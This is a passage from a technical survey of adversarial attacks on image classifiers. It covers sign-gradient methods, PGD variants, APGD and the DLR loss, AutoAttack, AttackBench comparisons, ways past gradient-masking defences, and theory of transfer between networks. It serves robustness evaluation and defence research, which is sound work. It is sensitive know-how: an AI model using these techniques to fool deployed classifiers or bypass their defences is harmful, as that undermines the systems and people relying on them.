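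"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven penalties on MNIST. With the change of variables and randomly chosen target labels, the margin between logits always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average change was 4.35. Three penalties built from probabilities instead of logits failed on about half the images. The target's probability is almost zero at the original image, and small changes there barely affect it, so the search makes progress only if the penalty's weight $c$ is very large. Near the boundary the probability rises steeply, and the same $c$ then makes the penalty outweigh the distance term.

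In this comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image with 10,000 steps for each, which takes up to 200,000 gradient computations, while FGSM needs one. The resulting changes can be tiny enough to make Inception-v3 misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. Rounding to the whole brightness steps of an image file may undo changes this small, so the attack checks the rounded image and repairs it if necessary. As Carlini and Wagner point out, FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change, so a large FGSM perturbation is weak evidence of how close the boundary is.

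### What the sign discards

The derivation of the sign step applies to a single step with a cap on the change to each pixel value. In I-FGSM and PGD, the cap applies to the total change over all steps. The attacker can choose how far each value moves in any one step, and the derivation doesn't require them all to move the same distance. Mądry and colleagues gave a practical reason for using the sign, that it "makes the choice of the step size simpler".

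Critics object that the sign discards the gradient's magnitudes, so a value with a derivative of 0.5 moves as far as one with a derivative of 0.02. In the three-pixel example, the angle between the sign step and the gradient is about 45 degrees. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that this difference in direction makes attacks inefficient. They report that their correction improved untargeted transfer attacks by 9.5% on average and 27.5% at most.

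Removing the sign is an old idea. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes a Fast Gradient Value method that adds the raw gradient to the image with no limit on any one pixel. But raw gradients tend to do worse than signed ones under an L∞ budget. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested both on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Seven steps of ordinary PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 43.19%, compared with 44.54% for seven steps with the raw gradient. PGD moved 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of the budget, while the raw version moved only 59.1% and left many near their starting point.

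Yang and colleagues put part of the blame on the clip. Suppose strong gradients push one value far past the cap while another barely reaches it. After clipping the two look the same, and the information about magnitude is gone. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total $\delta_t$ and clips only the copy that the network receives:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x + \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_t)), y\big) .$$

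The attacker clips the total change once more at the end. This update still applies the gradient to values beyond the cap, so they can move back within it, unlike with the clipped loss that Carlini and Wagner warned about.

RGD reduced the network's accuracy to 42.88%, slightly lower than PGD did. RGD matched or beat PGD in all 19 white-box comparisons on robust networks, but by at most 1.15 percentage points. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that RGD consistently outperforms PGD, which is true of these averages but omits how small the margin is. The advantage also shrinks as the number of steps grows. When Yang and colleagues used RGD for the first two of 100 steps in a stronger version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, accuracy fell by 0 to 0.33 points.

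RGD also lacks the convenience that Mądry and colleagues mentioned, since its step size is harder to choose. Yang and colleagues only had to try step sizes between 0.2 and 2 times the budget for PGD, but they searched from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw gradient. One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain of the correct label, so the right step size varies between networks and even between images.

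The gains are larger when the target is a different network. With ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, Yang and colleagues report these success rates:

| Target | PGD | PGD with raw gradient | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.6% | 42.8% | 81.1% |
| VGG-19 | 72.7% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% |
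| A robust ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 26.8% | 27.5% |

It is unclear whether the magnitudes explain this. When RGD starts from the original image, its final change is the sum of the gradients from all steps, multiplied by $\alpha$ and then clipped. With a large $\alpha$, most values end up at the cap, so the result is close to the sign of that sum. RGD therefore largely restores the sign operation at the end, and its difference from PGD may be that it adds up gradients over many steps. Momentum does something similar, but Yang and colleagues' transfer comparison does not include a momentum attack.

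Another approach keeps the sign but gives each pixel value its own weight. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) bases the weight on the logarithm of the derivative's size, standardised and then mapped to between 0 and 1. In the three-pixel example, derivatives with sizes in the ratio 25:5:1 get weights in the ratio of roughly 3:2:1. According to the paper, many derivatives are so small that a tiny numerical error can change the weights a lot, so the method averages rescaled gradients from several nearby points.

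That averaging makes the method hard to judge, because averaging nearby gradients improves transfer even with the plain sign. Wang and colleagues tested this method and three other replacements for the sign in their benchmark, averaging results over 13 classifiers and defences, including the source network. The fair comparison for each replacement is a plain-sign attack with the same additions.

| Attack | Map from gradient to step | Additions | Average success rate |
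|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Sign | None | 27.7% |
| I-FGS²M | Sign with weights that rise in stages | None | 31.4% |
| MI-FGSM | Sign | Momentum | 38.3% |
| AI-FGTM | Smooth tanh function in place of the sign | Momentum | 36.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adaptive step sizes in place of the sign | Momentum | 39.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Sign | Momentum and nearby gradients | 52.7% |
| SMI-FGRM | Sign with logarithmic weights | Momentum and nearby gradients | 53.9% |

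Replacing the plain sign changed the average by between −2.0 and +3.7 points, while adding momentum to I-FGSM raised it by 10.6. The last two attacks differed little overall, but their results varied by the type of model attacked. SMI-FGRM, the logarithmic method with momentum, did better than VMI-FGSM on all three CNNs other than the source, by 9.7 points on Inception-v3, but worse on all four transformers, by 6.0 points on ViT. The weights may not be the cause of these differences, because the two attacks also use their nearby gradients differently.

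## Which rule is strongest when the target itself supplies the gradient?

An attacker who has the target's own weights rarely fails against an ordinary network. I-FGSM's result on ResNet-50 was already near-perfect, so a better gradient rule could improve it very little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifier design, reports that AutoAttack, a strong white-box test, cut the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%. Researchers therefore compare white-box rules mostly on robust networks. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the target still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

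A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, so any such figure is only an upper limit. By 2020 this had become a serious problem for research on defences, because many published defences had looked robust only under weak attacks.

### A step size that adapts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these errors to PGD, the usual test. One cause is its fixed step size. A large step jumps back and forth across a peak in the loss, while a small one explores little of the region the perturbation budget allows. Too few steps also weaken the attack, but adding more soon stops helping because the loss levels off when the step size is fixed. Mądry and colleagues' experiments with restarts showed that using a single starting point adds some further error.

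The best step size also differs between networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε gave robust accuracies of 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5%. On a network trained with a variant of adversarial training, the same step sizes gave 59.2%, 58.2% and 51.3%. A tester who chose ε/4 because it worked best on the first network would have overestimated the second network's robust accuracy by at least 6.9 points.

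Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), asks the user only for the number of steps. With 100 steps it works as follows:

1. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Each update computes the ordinary PGD point $z_{t+1}$ and mixes it with the previous movement: $x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$.
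3. After 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, APGD checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

The early steps therefore search the whole perturbation budget, and the later ones refine the best result. If APGD halves the step size at every check, it ends at ε/128. The timing of the checks scales with the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps makes its first check after 220 steps. The loss in such a run rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher.

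### A loss that does not fade

PGD's other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Written in terms of the logits, this loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the entry of the label vector, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y], \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

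As the network becomes more confident, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, so every weight in the second formula shrinks towards zero. With two labels, the weights have magnitude 0.0067 when the correct logit leads by 5, and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ when it leads by 20.

In exact arithmetic, a small gradient would not matter to a signed step, which ignores the gradient's length. But in single precision, the usual number format, a probability of $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ rounds to exactly 1, so the term for the correct label disappears and the gradient's direction changes. When the correct label's logit leads by around 100, the weights on the other labels' terms also round to zero, so the gradient is zero and the step changes no pixel values. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies these rounding errors and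 describes MIFPE, an earlier loss designed to reduce them.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images. PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 78.9%, whatever the step size, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, although it doesn't change the network's predictions. The network's true robust accuracy was at most 40%.

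The margin between logits that Carlini and Wagner used avoids most of this. In its untargeted form, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, the two logits have weights of 1 and −1 however confident the network is, and PGD with this loss brought the same network down to about 40%. The margin still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it as well. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by a second difference of logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

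$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. Raising the second logit to 9 brings it to about −0.17, and it becomes positive once another label overtakes the correct one.

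The targeted version replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator with $z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})$. Without the second change, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the chosen label $t$ ranked third, and its gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks that their designers had defended against L∞ attacks. Averaged over these networks, the robust accuracies were:

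| Rule | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The PGD row shows the best of the six fixed settings tried. APGD's adaptive step size improves on it by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy with DLR gains about five more. More than half of that gain comes from three networks on which cross-entropy fails badly. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, APGD does slightly better with cross-entropy (44.6% accuracy left after the attack) than with DLR (46.0%). DLR therefore mainly protects against large errors. The margin loss is nearly as good on average, but it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

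Cross-entropy can also be higher for an image the model classifies correctly than for one it gets wrong. *SDM* (2026) calls the first kind "high-loss non-adversarial examples". Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.3 and no other label exceeds 0.2. The loss is 1.2, but the prediction is correct. If the correct label has 0.4 and another has 0.5, the loss is only 0.9 and the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximises the loss may therefore end on the first image. SDM splits the attack into stages and, in the later ones, uses a loss built from a ratio of probability differences. The paper reports that SDM clearly beats earlier methods, but its inventors ran the comparison, and such comparisons have often favoured the new attack.

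### Why four attacks are better than one

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The user has nothing to tune. The four are:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps;
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits;
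- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a linear estimate of the boundary, much as DeepFool does, again for nine labels;
- Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's output scores, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Running APGD with DLR against nine target classes makes it considerably stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version beat the untargeted one with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 points. Part of the gain may come from making nine runs instead of five, but each target also sends the search in a different direction, which a random restart does not guarantee.

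Adding an attack can lower the estimate of robust accuracy but never raise it, because an image counts as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on it. The size of the drop depends on the network. The table gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
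| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Control of the network's level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

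Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these networks. FAB does not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any additional images, although it is the best single attack on two others. Across all 49 deterministic networks in the study, the largest gap between an attack and the best one on the same network was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for APGD with targeted DLR, which makes it the safest single choice. The attacks can succeed on different images, so the four together beat the best one by almost two points on bilateral adversarial training. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the other three add almost nothing.

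AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a test using 180 restarts of 200 steps. But AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For example, the Square attack alone, with more queries and restarts, later reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

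### Comparing attacks at equal cost

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks, unlike AutoAttack, which tests defences. It collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some ordinary and some defended. Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which allowed about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. When an attack reached the limit, AttackBench gave it zero gradients and kept the best altered image so far.

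To compare attacks that fix the budget with attacks that minimise the change, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at ten budgets per image to find the smallest that worked. Every attack then yields a distance for each image, and so a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The score, called local optimality, compares the area $A$ under an attack's curve with the area $A^*$ for an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image:

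$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack fools the network on every image. Suppose a network starts with 100% accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10/255, and the best distances average 4/255. An attack whose distances average 5/255, with none above 10/255, scores (10 − 5)/(10 − 4), or 83%. Global optimality is the average of these scores over several networks.

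Under the L∞ norm, APGD came first on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its targeted version scored 97.6% and its untargeted version 97.5%, while I-FGSM scored 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. On ImageNet, targeted APGD scored 99.2% and I-FGSM 98%. So I-FGSM, the oldest iterative rule, comes within three points of the best when all the attacks get the same generous number of gradients. Under the L2 norm, DDN, which separates the direction of the change from its size, led on ImageNet and tied with APGD on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%.

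Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so its length does not set the step size. None of the attacks that rank first uses a fixed step size. Attacks near the top only occasionally use momentum or more elaborate optimisers.

Implementations of the same attack often differed much more than the leading attacks did from each other. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in one library, AdvLib, and 39.1% in its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the inventors' code used cross-entropy by default, whereas AdvLib used DLR. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes, the inventors' version scored 90.9% and the one in another library, ART, about 26%. ART starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the computing allowance before the search reached smaller perturbation budgets. That gap is partly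 an effect of the benchmark, since a user with more computing time might want the restarts. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, such as a version of DeepFool that crashes on certain labels. An attack reported to beat APGD or DeepFool may therefore have beaten only a weak implementation.

AttackBench compares only gradient-based attacks. On the k-winners-take-all network, one of its five CIFAR-10 targets, the best implementation of APGD scores 95.8% relative to those attacks. However, Croce and Hein had found Square, which does not use gradients, stronger on this defence.

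### When the gradient is useless

The k-winners-take-all network is an example of gradient masking, in which following the gradient does not lead to the misclassified images that exist within the budget. The network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps when a small change to the image changes which activations are strongest. The gradient measures only the slope between these jumps.

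Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. They distinguished three causes of masking and found a way around each.

Some defences shatter the gradient. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Because rounding changes the image very little, the attacker can keep it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity, with a derivative of 1, in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They found that using the approximation in the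 forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. Like LinBP, BPDA belongs to the source side of the attack.

Other defences add randomness, such as random resizing of the image, so one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker averages gradients over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. The last kind of defence uses a long chain of computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image first, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so it doesn't need to be differentiated.

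These techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh kept 55%, although in theory its accuracy should also have been zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

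- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without gradients do better than white-box attacks;
- attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images;
- random sampling within the budget finds misclassified images that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The k-winners-take-all row in the table above shows the second sign, with 20.4% for Square and 32.3% for the better APGD. Researchers still use these checks. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) supports its defence by showing that stronger attacks lower the network's accuracy further and that Square is weaker than every white-box part of AutoAttack.

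Passing the checks does not prove that the gradients are useful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking do not show them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves given a similar warning. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a more demanding check. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that recommends adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and evidence that each has converged. AutoAttack covers the last two fairly well, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

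### RobustBench and current practice

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, made AutoAttack its standard test and invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a network's robustness (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard grew to more than 120 networks in its first years. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as its standard tool.

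Some researchers now run a version that needs less compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which was much less effective on the networks the paper covers, and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Such a small gap is plausible for adversarially trained networks, where one good rule finds nearly all the adversarial examples, but the reduced version would be risky for an unfamiliar defence.

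Critics also question whether the test is realistic. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack at the leaderboard's usual budget of 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch almost all of them. A system could use such a detector to reject the images before classifying them. But an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it too, so a high detection rate against standard AutoAttack is weak evidence that the detector would catch an adaptive attack.

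## Why can an attack that beats its source fail on another network?

A rule that almost always fools its source network can fool other networks less often than a much cruder rule. Wang and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50 with FGSM and with ten steps of I-FGSM, then tested both sets on twelve other classifiers and defences. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as FGSM did, but it fooled each of the other twelve less often. The table gives success rates for the source and four of the targets, and includes two other rules that help explain the reversal.

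| Rule | ResNet-50 (the source) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| VA-I-FGSM (larger steps) | 99.4% | 53.2% | 46.4% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

FGSM fools VGG-16 more often than it fools ResNet-50, its source. So on at least 5.4% of the images, VGG-16 is wrong and ResNet-50 is right. Under Gu and colleagues' formal definition, an image transfers only if it fools the source first, so none of these images has transferred. VGG-16 may misclassify some of them even without an attack.

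Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, the usual explanation. I-FGSM fits the image to details of the source's loss that other networks do not share, much as a network can fit the quirks of its training images. But the two attacks also change the image by different amounts. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε. In this benchmark I-FGSM takes ten steps of ε/10, so a value moves that far only if its derivative keeps the same sign at all ten steps. The reversal may therefore occur just because I-FGSM's change is smaller in the L2 norm. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much a change made for a different network raises the target's loss.

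### What the target gains from the source's step

Let $g$ be the source's input gradient and $h$ the target's. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $\sum_i \delta_i h_i$, whichever network supplied $\delta$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put the best step for the source into this formula. Under an L2 budget, that step is $\varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, and the target's loss rises by

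$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert_2} = \varepsilon\,\lVert h \rVert_2 \cos(g, h) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert h \rVert_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the gain from a white-box attack on the target. The cosine between the two gradients, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of that gain that the transferred attack achieves.

The gain of a sign step on the target is $\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,h_i$, and the largest possible gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |h_i|$. If the two gradients agree in sign on pixel values that hold a share $A$ of the target's total absolute derivative, the step achieves a fraction $2A - 1$ of the largest possible gain. This fraction is zero when $A$ is one half.

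In the earlier three-pixel example, the source gradient was $(0.5, -0.1, 0.02)$. If the target gradient is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.05)$, the cosine between them is 0.71, so an L2 step along the source gradient gets 71% of the target's best gain. The sign step raises the target's loss by $0.3 - 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.15$ per unit of ε, only 27% of the possible 0.55. It does worse because the source's derivative for the second pixel value is small and has the wrong sign for the target. The L2 step hardly moves that value, while the sign step moves it by the full ε.

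With these numbers and a cap of 0.1 on each change, the sign step gains slightly more on the source than the gradient scaled to the cap. On the target, the sign step gains only 0.015, while the scaled gradient gains 0.026. Attackers still have reason to use the sign. In the transfer tests by Yang and colleagues, PGD with raw gradients did much worse than ordinary PGD on all three targets without adversarial training. A real image has over 100,000 pixel values, and many small derivatives can add up to a large gain if their signs match the target's somewhat more often than not.

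A poorly aligned transfer attack can also succeed, because white-box attacks need only a small part of the usual budget. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, white-box FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception-v3 at a budget of 2/255. To first order, a transfer attack at 16/255 matches that if it achieves one eighth of the largest gain possible on the target at that budget. This is only a rough guide because the linear approximation is poor over so large a change. Gu and colleagues describe a measure of the same share that avoids the approximation. It divides the change in the target's output under the transferred attack by the change under a white-box attack on the target.

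### Overfitting or a smaller change?

The first-order gain on the target from any change to the image is the product of the change's L2 length, the L2 length of the target's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The target's gradient at the original image is the same for FGSM and I-FGSM. In this approximation, I-FGSM can therefore gain less than FGSM because its change points in a worse direction for the target, as the overfitting explanation implies, or because its change is shorter.

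The two-variable loss used earlier to introduce I-FGSM, $a + 0.3b - 10ab$, shows how the direction can get worse. I-FGSM does much better than FGSM on this loss because it adapts to the product term. If a target has the same linear part but no product term, FGSM raises its loss by 0.13 and I-FGSM by only 0.07. Both changes have the same length, so I-FGSM does worse only because its direction fits a term that the target lacks. If the target has a product term with $c$ in place of 10, I-FGSM is the better attack when $c$ is above 3. Repeated steps can therefore help or hurt on another network, depending on how much of the source's curvature that network shares.

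The length of the change could matter just as much. A pixel value that rises in eight of the ten steps and falls in two ends up 9.6/255 from where it started, or 60% of the budget. If every value did this, the L2 length of the change would be about 14.6, compared with 24.3 for FGSM, and I-FGSM would need a cosine two-thirds larger to match FGSM.

Wang and colleagues report no L2 lengths, but one row of the table provides a partial test of whether length matters. VA-I-FGSM takes larger steps and lets pixel values overshoot the budget during the run, so more of them probably finish at its edge. It fools the source as often as I-FGSM does, yet it closes about nine-tenths of I-FGSM's gap to FGSM on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, and about half of it on ViT. The test is only partial because VA-I-FGSM also uses gradients for other labels. Momentum overtakes FGSM on all four targets, but that result fits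 both explanations, because momentum changes the direction of each step and also keeps the signs steadier from step to step, which makes the total change longer.

Demontis and colleagues also note that attacks tend to transfer better when they use the whole budget to make the source as confident as possible in a wrong label than when they stop at the smallest change that fools it. An image just across the source's decision boundary can fail to cross the target's if that boundary lies slightly further out.

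*LGV* (2022) found that I-FGSM from an ordinary source network improved until about 50 steps on all the targets it tested. This counts against the idea that every extra step increases overfitting and so reduces transfer, although extra steps of the same size also give more pixel values a chance to reach the edge of the budget. With a source that had undergone extra training at a high learning rate, success again peaked at around 50 steps on targets from the ResNet family, but on two Inception networks it was already falling by then. Overfitting would predict this pattern, with a decline only on architectures less similar to the source.

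The best evidence for overfitting comes from keeping the gradient rule fixed and changing the source network. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) tested attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 0.05 and 20 steps of 0.005. A pixel value can reach the edge of this budget even if five of the 20 steps move it the wrong way, so I-FGSM's shorter perturbations put it at less of a disadvantage than in the ImageNet benchmark. With a fully trained ResNet-18 as the source, I-FGSM reduced the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-18 to 22.4%, and MI-FGSM reduced it to 15.6%. With a source from an earlier stage of training, both attacks reduced it to about 2.2%.

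Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement to a less curved loss on the source network, with fewer local maxima, and to gradients that more closely resemble those of other networks. Momentum's advantage also disappeared, as we would expect if momentum helps mainly by carrying the attack past local maxima. But a smoother loss would also keep the gradient signs steadier, so the test does not fully separate the effect of direction from that of length. The effect was much smaller on ImageNet, where undertraining ResNet-18 lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy after MI-FGSM from 15.1% to 12.6%.

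Overfitting is probably real, but FGSM's lead over I-FGSM is poor evidence for it, because some of that lead probably comes from I-FGSM not using its full perturbation budget. A cleaner comparison would push every altered pixel value in I-FGSM's finished images to the edge of the budget, then test the images again.

### What predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues derive three quantities that should govern transfer, and each of them can be computed without running an attack.

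- The size of the target's input gradient, $\lVert h \rVert$, limits what any attack can gain, whichever source it comes from.
- The alignment of the source's and target's gradients sets the share of that gain that a transfer attack gets.
- The variability of the source's loss is its variance at a given image when the attacker retrains the source on fresh samples from the same distribution.

The variability of the source's loss across training sets gives a measure of overfitting. If new training data would move the peaks of that loss, an attack that reaches one of them has probably exploited a quirk of the training sample, and a target trained on other data is unlikely to have a peak in the same place. This analysis assumes that every attack uses its whole budget, so it leaves out the difference in length between FGSM and I-FGSM perturbations.

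They tested the theory on two small tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. For the digits, they trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers were two kinds of support vector machine, logistic regression, ridge regression, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each, where regularisation is a training penalty that favours simpler functions. The malware attacks could only add features to a program, because removing some might have broken it.

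The results mostly agreed with the theory. Within each type of classifier that could be attacked directly, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients, was easier to fool, and was the worse source for attacks on other classifiers. Its loss also varied more between training sets. Sources trained on only 20% of the data transferred about as well as those trained on all of it. Better-aligned pairs of classifiers produced more similar changes to the image, and transfer attacks between them came closer to the error rate of a white-box attack.

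The theory has limits even on these tasks. Gradient size and variability are only comparable between classifiers of the same type. For example, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the digit classifiers but was not the most vulnerable. Random forests have no useful gradient, so the first-order formula does not apply to them, yet attacks crafted on other classifiers fooled them easily. One tree checked whether a certain pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel value a little, which is enough to cross a threshold on most paths through a tree. Forests resisted the malware attacks much better because those attacks changed only a few features.

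Measuring alignment requires the target's gradient. When the target is hidden, an attacker can only estimate alignment on other networks and hope that the target resembles them. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend a simple, strongly regularised source. Their evidence comes from two-label tasks far smaller than ImageNet.

### Do flat maxima transfer better?

Much recent work connects transfer to the shape of the loss around the altered image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines a flat maximum as a region where small changes to the network's weights hardly change the loss. Other papers define flatness using small changes to the image instead. In both versions, the target's loss resembles a shifted or distorted copy of the source's, so an image on a narrow peak of the source's loss may miss the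 corresponding peak on the target. The idea comes from research linking flat minima of the training loss to better performance on new data, though that link is uncertain.

For example, suppose the source's loss is $5 - 4d^2$ around a sharp peak and $4 - d^2$ around a flat one, where $d$ is the distance from the peak. An attack on the source should choose the sharp peak, where the loss is 5. If the target has the same two peaks shifted by a distance of 1, the image at the source's sharp peak has a loss of only 1 on the target, while the image at the flat peak has a loss of 3. If the shift is 0.5, the sharp peak is still better, with a loss of 4 against 3.75. How much flatness helps therefore depends on how far the peaks shift between the networks and how much loss on the source the attacker gives up for it.

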